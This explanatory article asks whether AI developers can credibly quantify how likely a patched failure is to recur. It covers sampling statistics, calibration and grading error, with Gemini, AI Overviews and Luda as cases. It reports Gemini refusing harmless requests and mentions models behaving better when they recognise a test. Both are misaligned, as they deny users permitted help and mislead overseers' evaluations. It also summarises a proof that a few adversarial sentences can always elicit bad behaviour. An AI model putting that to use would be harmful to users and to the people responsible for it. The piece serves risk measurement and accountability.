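# Can AI firms say how likely a fixed failure is to return?

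## What a probability of recurrence means and how it is checked

Generative AI models produce text, images or other material in response to users' requests. Some of this material is harmful, such as instructions for making a poison or sexual images of a real person. The developer may then withdraw the model or patch it, and before the model returns to service someone will ask how likely the same failure is to happen again. Developers usually answer that they cannot promise it will not. This answer is honest but gives almost no information, because it is equally true of a model that fails once a century and one that fails every hour. A probability would give the public more information, provided that it was accurate and people outside the firm could check it.

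A probability of recurrence depends on what counts as the same failure. The failure class is the written rule that defines this. The failure rate is the share of responses that fall in the class, and the residual failure rate is the share that still do after the fix.

### Why the same request can fail on one try and not the next

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it might write next, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls this choice, so that at zero the software should always pick the most likely token, and above zero it sometimes picks a less likely one. Each token influences the ones after it, so one unusual pick near the start can change the rest of the reply.

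Some variation remains even when the temperature is set to zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) traces much of it to batching. A server processes one user's request together with other users' requests, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this noise is significant for token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible close to 0 or 1. For rare failures, then, the deliberate random draw probably matters more than the hardware. Answers can also change because the model itself has changed. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), cloud providers may put a new version of a model behind an old name without telling anyone, so a failure rate measured in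 March may not describe the model in use in June.

Some failures may appear only when a model is sampled many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, with no trick wording, to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An engineer who reruns the offending request ten times after a patch and gets ten clean replies has therefore learned rather little, because a request that still fails 1% of the time would pass that check about nine times in ten.

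### Rate, recurrence probability and confidence bound

"The risk is one in a million" can mean three different things, so a firm can say it truthfully and still be misunderstood. It could be the failure rate per response. It could be the recurrence probability, which is the chance of at least one failure within a stated exposure (the number of responses the system will give over a given period). Or it could be a loose report of a confidence bound, meaning that the firm has tested the model and is 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million.

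The failure rate and the recurrence probability are linked by a short formula. If each response fails with probability p, it is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent responses are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

and for small p this is very close to 1 − exp(−np), where np is the expected number of failures.

A probability of recurrence is meaningful only if it comes with the number of responses it covers. If a model fails once in every 10 million responses, the probability that the failure recurs is about 10% over 1 million responses, about 63% over 10 million, and above 99.99% over 100 million. Large services are at the high end of this range because, as Angell and colleagues note, people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion responses a day, this model would fail about 100 times daily.

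The probability of at least one failure is different from the expected number of failures. Angell and colleagues equate the two in a footnote. They take a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and set the probability of at least one harmful output equal to np, the number of queries times the chance of harm per query, which is 1. But np is the expected number of harmful outputs per day. The probability of at least one is 63%, because some days have more than one and about 37% of days have none. The approximation P ≈ np works only when np is well below 1.

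The formula also requires responses to be independent. Differences in risk between queries are a small complication. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query i its own probability p_i and writes the chance of at least one failure as 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). If the queries are random draws from the same pool, the average of the p_i can replace p in the simpler formula. Clustering causes larger errors. Suppose that failures still average one per 10 million responses but arrive in bursts of a hundred, because people copy a prompt that triggers the failure from social media. Over 10 million responses, the chance of any failure drops from 63% to about 1%, but any failure is one of a hundred. Assuming independence would therefore overstate the chance of any failure and badly understate how many occur together.

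### What a test without failures shows

In practice nobody knows p, so the firm tests the patched model N times and, if the fix has worked, sees no failures. Surgeons are in the same position when they report a series of operations without complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that complications could still occur, and that after n patients without one, the true risk could be as high as 3/n.

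This is the rule of three, which follows from the expression above. If the true rate is p, then N independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N. If the true rate were any higher, N clean tests would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/N is an upper 95% confidence bound. The approximation is good once N exceeds 30 or so.

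A million clean tests thus give a bound of 3 failures per million responses. If the true rate were at the bound, the next 10 million responses would contain about 30 failures. If the true rate were one in 10 million, the model would pass the test 90% of the time and would then have a 63% probability of failing at least once in the next 10 million responses. The same limit applies to the method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used at OpenAI, which replays past conversations with a new model. They acknowledge in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

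The 95% describes the testing procedure, not the probability that the rate lies below the bound or that the failure stays away. Calculating a recurrence probability from a clean test also requires a prior, a distribution over the rates that seemed plausible before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the result depends on the prior. In their example, an established contrast agent for medical imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the chance that the next patient reacts is 0.022%. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, would give about 0.6%.

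The same spread appears with a language model. After N clean tests, a uniform prior gives a probability of n/(N + n + 1) for at least one failure in the next n responses. With a million clean tests and 10 million further responses, that is 91%. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that puts more weight on failure rates near 0 and 1, gives about 70%. Statisticians call both priors noninformative. Neither makes much sense for a fault that engineers have just tried to remove, because each assigns half its probability to failure rates above 50%. A sensible prior would start from the failure rate before the fix and the record of similar fixes, and usually only the firm has either.

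A firm can't safely avoid this choice by quoting the upper bound, because a cautious input can produce an incautious output, as Winkler and colleagues show with an example. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive in a screening programme that had returned about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if they used the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% if they used their best estimate, 1 in 14,000. A developer would make the same mistake if it used an upper bound for the old model's failure rate to report how much a patch had lowered the rate, because it could overstate the improvement.

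### Calibration and scoring

A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Suppose a firm puts the probability that a failure will return in the first month at 10%. A month without the failure does not show that the forecast was right, because forecasts of 1% or 40% would also have fitted that outcome. A recurrence would not show that it was wrong either, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen.

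A series of forecasts, however, can be checked for calibration. Forecasts are calibrated when events given a 10% chance occur about one time in ten, events given 50% about half the time, and so on. The table shows three imaginary firms that each forecast the same 100 relaunches, 30 of which end in a recurrence.

| Firm | Stated probability | Relaunches | Recurrences | Observed share | Brier score, all 100 |
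|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0.170 |
| A | 50% | 50 | 25 | 50% | |
| B | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.210 |
| C | 1% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0.219 |
| C | 20% | 50 | 25 | 50% | |

Firms A and B are both calibrated, but Firm B gave the overall average as its forecast every time, which doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular relaunch should go ahead. Firm A's forecasts separate the risky relaunches from the safer ones. Firm C's forecasts separate them equally well but always understate the risk.

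Forecasts can therefore be calibrated without being informative. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) define calibration as depending on both the forecasts and the events, and sharpness, or how concentrated the forecasts are, as depending on the forecasts alone. They want forecasts to be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. Firm B is like their climatological forecaster, who issues the long-run distribution regardless of today's weather. In their simulation of 10,000 rounds, four forecasters, including the climatological one, passed the usual graphical check of calibration, though only one of the four used the true distribution. The paper deals with continuous quantities such as wind speed, but the same warning applies to yes-or-no events.

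It takes a fairly long series of forecasts to judge whether a firm is well calibrated. If a calibrated firm makes 50 forecasts of 10%, it should expect 5 recurrences, but any number from 1 to 9 would be unremarkable. Gross overconfidence can be detected with fewer forecasts. If Firm C's 1% had been correct, the chance of five or more recurrences in 50 relaunches would have been about one in 7,000.

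Developers don't relaunch a withdrawn model 50 times to see how often a failure returns, so they need another series of forecasts to check. A developer can forecast many failure classes at every release, although classes that share a cause tend to go wrong together and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent classes. It can also forecast failure rates, which are much easier to check. A forecast of 20 failures per 100,000 responses implies about 200 in a million, so a count of 400 would discredit it, whereas a recurrence forecast yields only a single yes or no from the same million responses. But failure rates high enough to check this way also make recurrence practically certain at any realistic level of use. A good record on common failures is therefore evidence about the firm's methods, but it doesn't directly test the firm's forecasts for rare ones.

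The last column of the table gives each firm's Brier score, a measure Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average of (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a firm believes that the true probability is q and states f, its expected score is (f − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when f equals q. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. They give the firm no better expected score for stating a probability lower than it believes to reassure customers, or higher to satisfy its lawyers. The Brier score also rewards informative forecasts, which is why Firm A scores better than Firm B. Firm C has the worst score because its bias raises the score slightly more than its sorting lowers it.

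The Brier score does little to distinguish between forecasts of very rare events. If one firm gives a failure a probability of 1%, another gives it one in a million, and the failure happens, their scores are 0.98 and 1.00, though the second firm was far more wrong. A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, yields 4.6 and 13.8. Williams and colleagues used a logarithmic rule, which is also proper, to test their forecasts of misbehaviour rates, and they note that it penalises overconfident errors.

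### Errors that the sampling formulas leave out

The formulas above account only for sampling error. Running ten times as many tests cuts 3/N to a tenth, but it doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

Traffic, the requests that real users send, may differ from the requests in the test. Suppose that one request in 10,000 involves a dangerous subject and that the model fails on one in 1,000 of those. The failure rate is then one in 10 million. If a news story raises the share of such requests to one in 100, the rate rises to one in 100,000, and 10 million responses produce about 100 failures where the firm expected one, even though the model has not changed. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can partly correct for such a shift but cannot anticipate changes over time. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new tools and seasonal habits among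 the causes, and advise readers to treat a forecast as conditional on the traffic it was based on.

A grader also has to decide which outputs are failures, and at this scale it is usually another model. When failures are rare, its mistakes can easily outnumber them. If the true rate is one in 10 million and the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 100,000, false alarms outnumber real failures by about a hundred to one. If the grader instead misses half of the real failures, a test of N responses that finds none is only as informative as N/2 correctly graded responses, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/N to 6/N. Angell and colleagues also used an automated judge in their repeated-sampling tests, so grading errors could have affected their results. If that judge had wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those errors alone would have given 63% of the requests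 at least one reply marked harmful. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate was lower than that, at least on that model's replies.

Evaluation awareness is harder to quantify. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does with users, so N clean results put an upper limit on the failure rate only under test conditions. OpenAI has measured how often its models recognise tests, and the results are covered in the discussion of its GPT-5.4 forecast.

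A firm can define the failure class badly. Jones and colleagues wanted the probability that a model would explain how to make chlorine gas, and they used three stand-ins: the probability of one specific sentence, the probability of the keyword "bleach" at the right point in that sentence, and the share of sampled replies that contained the keyword anywhere. Each is a reasonable reading of the same behaviour, but each gives a different number. A firm under pressure could choose definitions that differ far more. Recurrence is almost impossible if the class is "this exact image" and almost certain within hours if it is "any offensive image". Either forecast could be perfectly calibrated and still be useless to the people who were harmed. The firm has to base the definition on the harm that led to the withdrawal and settle it before the relaunch, or it could dismiss any new incident as a different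 failure. Williams and colleagues settle their definitions in advance by freezing their list of misbehaviours and their graders' instructions before they compare forecast and outcome.

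## Google in 2024: no promise about Gemini's images, a published rate for AI Overviews

Google had two public failures with generative AI in the first half of 2024. In February it withdrew Gemini's ability to generate images of people, and when it restored the feature in August it published no failure rate. In May it kept AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, online while engineers repaired them, and published a failure rate of less than one in 7 million. The usual reasons for not making promises about Gemini's images also apply to AI Overviews, so they can't alone explain why Google published no rate for the images.

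### Gemini's images of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that by 21 February users were posting pictures showing the US Founding Fathers as people of colour. One user complained that he could not get a picture of a white man. On 22 February Google paused all images of people and said it would release an improved version soon. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said Google wanted open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, to produce a varied range of people, but that historical subjects needed more care.

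On 23 February, a Google senior vice president gave a fuller account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), which named two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

"I can't promise that Gemini won't occasionally generate embarrassing, inaccurate or offensive results," Raghavan wrote. He promised that Google would act whenever it identified a problem and would test extensively before switching the feature back on, but he gave no failure rate with either promise. He recommended Google Search for reliable information, and three months later its AI summaries went wrong too.

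Six months later, on 28 August, Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reported that Google was bringing back images of people. At first, only paying subscribers had access, and only in English. The feature ran on a new model, Imagen 3, and Google ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, and very violent or sexual scenes. As evidence of improvement, Google's *New in Gemini* listed technical changes, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. It gave no results from any of these and warned that not every image would be perfect.

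Google's technical report on the model, *Imagen 3* (2024), has more numbers, but hardly any concern the failure that led to the pause. On content safety, it reports that Imagen 3 broke Google's policies less often than Imagen 2, but gives neither model's rate. It gives more detail on the depiction of people. Google's testers generated 100 images for each of 140 professions and sorted them by apparent age, gender and skin tone. In a separate test with generic requests for people, all the images for a request showed the same apparent gender in 50% of requests with Imagen 2 and 15% with Imagen 3.

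Those figures measure whether the model shows variety where Google wants it. In February Gemini had shown variety where it didn't belong, and a model could do well on both tests while still drawing the delegates to the Constitutional Convention as a diverse group. In another test, testers looked for this problem by checking for mismatches between the images and the people requested, including groups defined by history or culture. They concluded that the model "matched user expected behavior", but the report does not give the number of requests, the number of mismatches or the definition of a mismatch. All these tests were of the image model, Imagen 3, but the system that failed in February was Gemini's image feature, and Raghavan attributed the errors to the way Google tuned that feature. Google checked finished applications separately.

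Google could have published a useful failure rate without running a huge test or promising perfection. If it had tried 3,000 varied historical requests on the finished product and found no mismatches, it could have reported with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such requests was below one in 1,000. It would also have needed to publish how often the model wrongly refused requests, because a model that refuses every historical request makes no historical errors.

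Gemini still makes pictures of people in 2026, but it no longer uses Imagen 3. Google moved the app to a newer image model in August 2025, so a failure rate measured for the 2024 relaunch would not apply to the current system.

### What the reasons for uncertainty rule out

Randomness explains little of what happened in February 2024, though developers often cite it when they decline to make a promise. Google's tuning skewed the pictures consistently in one direction, and users easily found examples. Even if the fault had affected only one historical picture in ten, a test of 50 requests for such pictures would have had about a 99.5% chance of finding it. Randomness is also a poor reason to withhold a probability, because testers can estimate the failure rate of a random process with fixed settings.

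The variety of possible requests is a better reason for caution. No firm can test every sentence that a user might type, and some of the sentences that cause trouble have never been typed before. But a firm can estimate a failure rate from a random sample of real traffic, as a pollster does from a sample of voters, because the sample includes strange requests in proportion to how often they arrive. The sample can't cover requests that become common only later. If 2% of next month's requests are of a new kind and the model fails on every one, the failure rate rises by about two percentage points. That worst case is usually too pessimistic to be much use, but it does limit how much new requests can raise the rate when their share is known.

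Fixes can also cause new faults, as happened with Gemini. Raghavan explained that Google had tuned the feature to avoid the mistakes of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures, and to work well for users all over the world. The tuning for variety produced the historically false images. Later fixes to xAI's chatbot Grok also caused new faults. A firm therefore has to test the patched system again, for overcorrection as well as the original fault. It can't just subtract the failures that the patch was meant to prevent from the old failure rate and publish the result. Forecasting then takes more work, but it is still possible in principle.

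### A proof that some prompt will always work

Users who want the model to fail are harder to account for, because they search for a request that will make it fail instead of sending an ordinary one. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that under certain assumptions such a request always exists.

They score each sentence on some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. They then treat the language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

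model = α × bad source + (1 − α) × good source

The weight α is the bad source's share of the mixture before the user types anything, and safety training makes it small. The theorem requires three things. First, α must be greater than zero. Second, the bad source must stay bad after any prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. Third, the two sources must remain distinguishable, which means that when sentences come from the bad source, the logarithm of the ratio of their probability under the bad source to their probability under the good source must grow by more than β per sentence, on average.

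If all three conditions hold, then for any small margin ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

The prompt works like evidence about which source is writing. Each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds that the bad source is writing by roughly e^β, so the odds grow exponentially and soon overcome a tiny α. If α is one in 66 million, β is 6 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 3.6, so four sentences are enough. A repair that made α a thousand times smaller would add only a little over one sentence to the number needed.

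These values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. They also tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat. Since nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, they trained a copy of the model to behave badly and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. The original began to behave badly too after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted.

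How much the theorem proves about a real product depends on its assumptions. Any model can easily be written as a mixture of two sources, but it is much less obvious that the sources stay distinguishable as the prompt gets longer, or that the bad one never improves. The theorem also assumes that every sentence has a true score, and it covers only the next sentence the model writes. It still applies if a service uses the common safeguard of generating several replies and keeping the best, because choosing among n replies adds only ln n to the bracket. But it does not cover a service that runs a separate filter over the model's replies, and Wolf and colleagues accept that a limit on prompt length might protect a model.

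Even if every assumption holds, the theorem shows only that a harmful prompt exists, not how often people will send one. Wolf and colleagues prove, with one further assumption, that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the bad source will work, but ordinary users do not write by drawing sentences from that source. Suppose that a share q of real requests contains a prompt that always causes the failure, and that the model fails on the remaining requests at rate p. The overall failure rate is then q + (1 − q)p. The theorem gives a reason to doubt any claim that q is exactly zero, but q could be one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the firm can estimate it from its traffic.

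The best argument against stating a probability is that q can change quickly. Morris quotes a user who made a game of trying to get Gemini to draw a white man, and such games can multiply hostile requests overnight. People also look for new prompts once a patch blocks the old ones. Firms should therefore include the assumed level of hostile traffic in any forecast.

### AI Overviews and the rate of one in 7 million

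Google published a rate for AI Overviews even though the feature had all of these problems. It began as an opt-in experiment in May 2023 and reached all US users a year later, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Within days it had suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza. Liz Reid, then head of Search, responded on 30 May 2024 in *AI Overviews*, a post on Google's blog.

Reid explained that overviews rely on web pages and generally go wrong when the system misinterprets the query or the page, or when there are few good pages to use. Her main example was the query "How many rocks should I eat?", which almost nobody had searched for before the answer went viral. One of the few pages on the subject was satire republished by a geological software company, and the overview repeated it. Before launch, Google had tested the feature with red-teaming, samples of typical queries and a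 share of live searches. After launch, users entered many new queries, including nonsensical ones that seemed designed to produce errors. Reid also warned that many of the circulating screenshots were fake.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes to AI Overviews. It got better at detecting nonsensical queries, relied less on satire and forum posts, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of search. In the same post, it reported that it had found a content-policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview.

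Google's rate of one in 7 million covers only violations, meaning overviews with information that was potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules. It is not the chance of a wrong answer. Google discusses wrong answers separately in the post, and claims only that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older search feature that displays an extract from a web page. It does not say whether the glue and rocks answers counted as violations. Google mentions the rate directly after describing how it monitors feedback and outside reports, and does not say whether anyone also graded a random sample. If it relied on reports, it missed every violation that nobody reported.

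The denominator is unusual too, because Google counted unique queries, not searches. Suppose 7 million different queries produce 70 million overviews, and one query leads to a violation. If only one person searches for it, one overview in 70 million is a violation. If 10,000 people do, the share is one in 7,000. Google's rate would be one in 7 million in both cases.

Google did not publish how many queries it had checked or what period they came from. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 7 million would take about 21 million properly graded queries with no violations. The figure also covers only overviews that Google had already shown, probably including many from before the repairs, and Google did not present it as a forecast for the repaired system.

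### How many violations the rate allows

Even this low rate allows many violations at Google's scale. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 reprint of a New York Times article. That is about 13.7 billion a day. The share that produces an overview is less certain. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received an overview for 13.7% of them. If the same share held for all searches, Google would show about 1.9 billion overviews a day, and one violation in 7 million would mean about 270 a day, or 98,000 a year.

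This calculation applies a 2024 rate to 2026 traffic. It also assumes that the queries behind violations are about as popular as other queries and produce the violation every time. The result also depends on the share of searches that show an overview. Tom's Guide's *It looks like Google is backpedalling on AI Overviews in Search results* cites estimates by the search-marketing firm BrightEdge that this share fell from 27% at launch to 11% within weeks. With the same search volume, those shares would give about 530 and 215 violations a day. Trending queries are not typical either, as more than half of the sample concerned sport, and queries phrased as questions produced an overview 65% of the time.

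Because Google reported "less than" one in 7 million, 270 a day is an upper limit on the violations it would have found, not a best estimate. But the exact figure barely affects the conclusion about recurrence. Even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, there would be about a 93% chance of at least one violation on any given day. At the published rate, a violation within the next hour would be practically certain. Google could have predicted this in 2024 with much more confidence than it could have promised that violations would stop.

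### How often the overviews are wrong

AI Overviews is now a much larger product. Digiday's *Google's AI Overviews reach over 2 billion monthly users* reports that it passed 2 billion monthly users in July 2025, in more than 200 countries and territories. Google has also changed the underlying model, so the 2024 rate is old evidence even about policy violations.

The best independent test of the overviews' accuracy comes from Oumi, an AI company that ran it at the New York Times's request. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions compiled by OpenAI, and ran 4,326 searches on two occasions. The overviews' answers were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% of the time in February 2026, when they used Gemini 3.

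Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. The second objection is more serious, because a test of hard questions can't establish the error rate across all searches, most of which may be easier. Oumi also repeated a search several times if no overview appeared, which ordinary users seldom do, and it used another AI model to grade the answers, with people checking only small samples. Oumi has a commercial interest too, since it sells tools for building AI models, including ones that detect unsupported claims. Still, errors in the questions would have to be very common to bring a 9% error rate near one in 7 million. The two figures differ by a factor of about 630,000, mostly because they measure different kinds of failure.

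The Miami Herald text gives Oumi's estimate that Google provides tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Nine per cent of 5 trillion searches a year is about 51 million an hour, but this number needs correcting because it assumes that every search shows an overview. If only 13.7% do, as Xu and colleagues found, the estimate falls to about 7 million an hour. This still assumes that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions.

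Xu and colleagues used queries closer to real traffic, but they tested whether the cited pages supported the overviews, not whether the overviews were true. They split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of all claims, a page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%. Part of the 11.0% comes from the method. The researchers did not read social media posts, and the share would fall to about 5.3% if every claim counted as unsupported in an overview that cited such posts was in fact supported. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the crawler reached them.

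Oumi found that 33% of claims lacked support, three times as many. It used different questions and a different standard, comparing each claim with the passages Google had highlighted rather than the whole page.

Outsiders can at least check the wrong-answer rate easily. With 4,326 searches, the sampling error on 91% accuracy is less than one percentage point either way, so a forecast of 95% on the same questions would clearly have been wrong. Google's violation rate is far harder to check. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 overviews in 40 days, and at that pace collecting 21 million would take about 300 years.

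## Luda and Kumma: relaunches after harmful replies

Google measured its one in 7 million on a product that stayed online. Two smaller companies withdrew chatbots because of harmful replies and later brought them back. Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, had a numerical target for the return of its chatbot Luda in 2022 and reported doing slightly better. FoloToy, a toymaker based in Singapore, put its talking bear Kumma back on sale in 2025 and described its safety work without giving any numbers. Scatter Lab's percentage is more informative than FoloToy's description, but it covers every kind of unsafe reply, so readers can learn little from it about the hateful replies that led to Luda's withdrawal.

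### Why Luda's first tests missed the problem

Luda, which some English reports call Iruda, imitated a 20-year-old female student and launched on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* lists some of the replies that ended the service less than three weeks later. Luda called lesbians "disgusting", described Black people as creepy and, when asked about disability, said that disabled people had to die. Scatter Lab apologised on 11 January 2021 and withdrew the chatbot. The company was also in trouble for training Luda on private messages from users of another of its apps, and South Korea's privacy regulator later ordered it to pay 103.3 million won, about $90,000.

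Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told 채 (2021) in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* how the company had tested Luda before the launch. About 2,000 people used the chatbot over six months. The company collected biased and violent keywords from their conversations and banned Luda from using them. After the launch, 820,000 people talked to Luda, and Kim admitted the list of banned words was insufficient.

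The size of the pilot explains part of this. Suppose one person in 2,000 raises a subject in a way that leads to a hateful reply. A pilot with 2,000 randomly chosen people would have a 37% chance of including no such person. The 820,000 later users would include about 410 of them, and a screenshot from any one could start a scandal.

A list of banned words was also a poor way to catch these replies. "Creepy" is harmless in a conversation about a horror film but hateful as an answer to a question about Black people. Kim similarly said that "I don't like that person" may or may not be discriminatory, depending on the context. For the new version, three people would check whether training data were discriminatory. Someone grading a chatbot's replies also needs context, so they need to see the user's message as well as the answer.

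Scatter Lab decided to discard both Luda's database and its dialogue model, as Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. The relaunched Luda was therefore a new system with the same name.

### What 99.56% safe means for a user

Luda 2.0 launched on 27 October 2022. Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* reports that Scatter Lab had compared it with the previous model in a split test from 4 to 23 October. The company also checked a random sample of Luda 2.0's replies and found that 99.56% were safe, against a target of 99%. The sample probably came from the split test. If so, it included awkward subjects about as often as users raised them, which a set of questions written by engineers might not.

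An unsafe rate of 0.44% is about one reply in 227. The table gives the recurrence probability for one user, calculated with the formula, at this rate and at the rate Luda would have had if it had only just met its target.

| Replies received | Chance of an unsafe reply at 0.44% | Chance of an unsafe reply at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 10% |
| 100 | 36% | 63% |
| 300 | 73% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99.9% |

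Scatter Lab reported that the share of users with more than 300 "conversations" on their first day was 67% higher with the new model. "Conversations" probably means single exchanges, since nobody holds 300 separate conversations in a day. If so, these users received more than 300 replies that day. Many of them would have received at least one unsafe reply, and the 99% target allowed for almost all of them to receive one.

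The table assumes that unsafe replies are spread evenly among users, which is unlikely. If a tenth of users received all of them because of the subjects they raised, only about 10% of people who received 300 replies would see an unsafe one, but they would see about 13 each. The average per user would be 1.3 in either case.

Weekly conversation volume per user was about 40% higher with the new model, so its unsafe rate had to be about 29% lower than the previous model's to keep the number of unsafe replies per user the same. Lee gives no unsafe rate for the previous model. If 820,000 people had come back and received only ten replies each, an unsafe rate of 0.44% would have meant about 36,000 unsafe replies.

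### How reliable the percentage is

Lee does not report how many replies Scatter Lab sampled. If it sampled 10,000, then 44 were unsafe, and the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate runs from roughly 0.32% to 0.59%, which is well within Luda's target. But one unsafe reply in 227 would also give 99.56%, so the two decimal places do not prove that the sample was large. With only 227 replies, the interval would extend to about 2.4%, and the company could not have ruled out that Luda missed its target by a wide margin. About 1,360 replies, six of them unsafe, would have been enough to bring the whole interval below 1%.

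It is also unclear who graded the replies and whether the graders saw the earlier messages in each conversation. If they missed more than 56% of the unsafe replies, Luda failed to meet its target. The 99% target is meaningful if Scatter Lab chose it before the test and would have delayed the launch after a worse result, but Lee does not report when the company set it or what would have happened if Luda had missed it.

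Most important, Lee does not define "safe". The rule might have covered insults to minorities, sexual messages, encouragement of violence and leaks of personal information, or only some of these. Scatter Lab dealt with leaks mainly by replacing identifying details in the training data and having the new model compose its own sentences instead of using ones that people had written. That should make leaks much less likely, but language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so the company would still have needed to measure how often this happened.

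### Why hateful replies could hide in the total

The overall rate of unsafe replies would be a poor measure of how often Luda gives the kind of reply that caused its withdrawal, even with a careful definition, a large sample and perfect graders. Suppose one message in 1,000 is about lesbians, disabled people or Black people, and Luda answers every one of them with abuse. Those answers would make up only 0.1% of all replies. If other unsafe replies made up another 0.34%, Luda could still have scored 99.56% and passed the test easily.

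The first Luda might also have passed, since most of its conversations may have been harmless small talk. Nobody published a safe-response rate for it, so readers can't tell from the 99.56% rate how much the rebuilding helped.

If graders count every hateful reply as unsafe, the overall unsafe rate sets an upper limit on the hateful rate. Scatter Lab could have lowered this limit with very little extra work by sorting the unsafe replies in its sample by type. If none of the 44 unsafe replies in the assumed sample of 10,000 had been hateful, the rule of three would have put the hateful rate below 0.03%. That limit would still have allowed about 2,500 hateful replies among 8.2 million, but it would have applied specifically to hateful replies, the relevant type of failure.

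Scatter Lab also tried to change what users sent. In August 2022 it introduced a model to detect abusive users and a system to penalize them, and it planned to make the penalties stricter after the launch. If penalties reduce the number of hostile messages, they reduce unsafe replies without any change in the chatbot. The 99.56% figure therefore depends partly on how well the penalties work.

The company planned to keep watching for problem keywords after the launch. This can catch known insults quickly, but it cannot show whether the 99.56% figure was still accurate, and the 2020 pilot had already shown how much keywords miss. A second random sample a month later would have been a better check.

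Scatter Lab's in-house lawyer, Ha Joo-young, told Moon (2025), in *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens*, that the company "could not afford another mistake" and had brought in outside experts. By 2025 its main success was Zeta, a service on which people chat with many different characters. A reviewer in Asia Economy's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults* found plenty of profanity and provocative material on Zeta, which was open to users from the age of 14. Zeta is a different product with different characters, so this is not a recurrence of Luda's failure, and Zeta's users can take no reassurance from Luda's 99.56%.

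### Kumma's failures in long conversations

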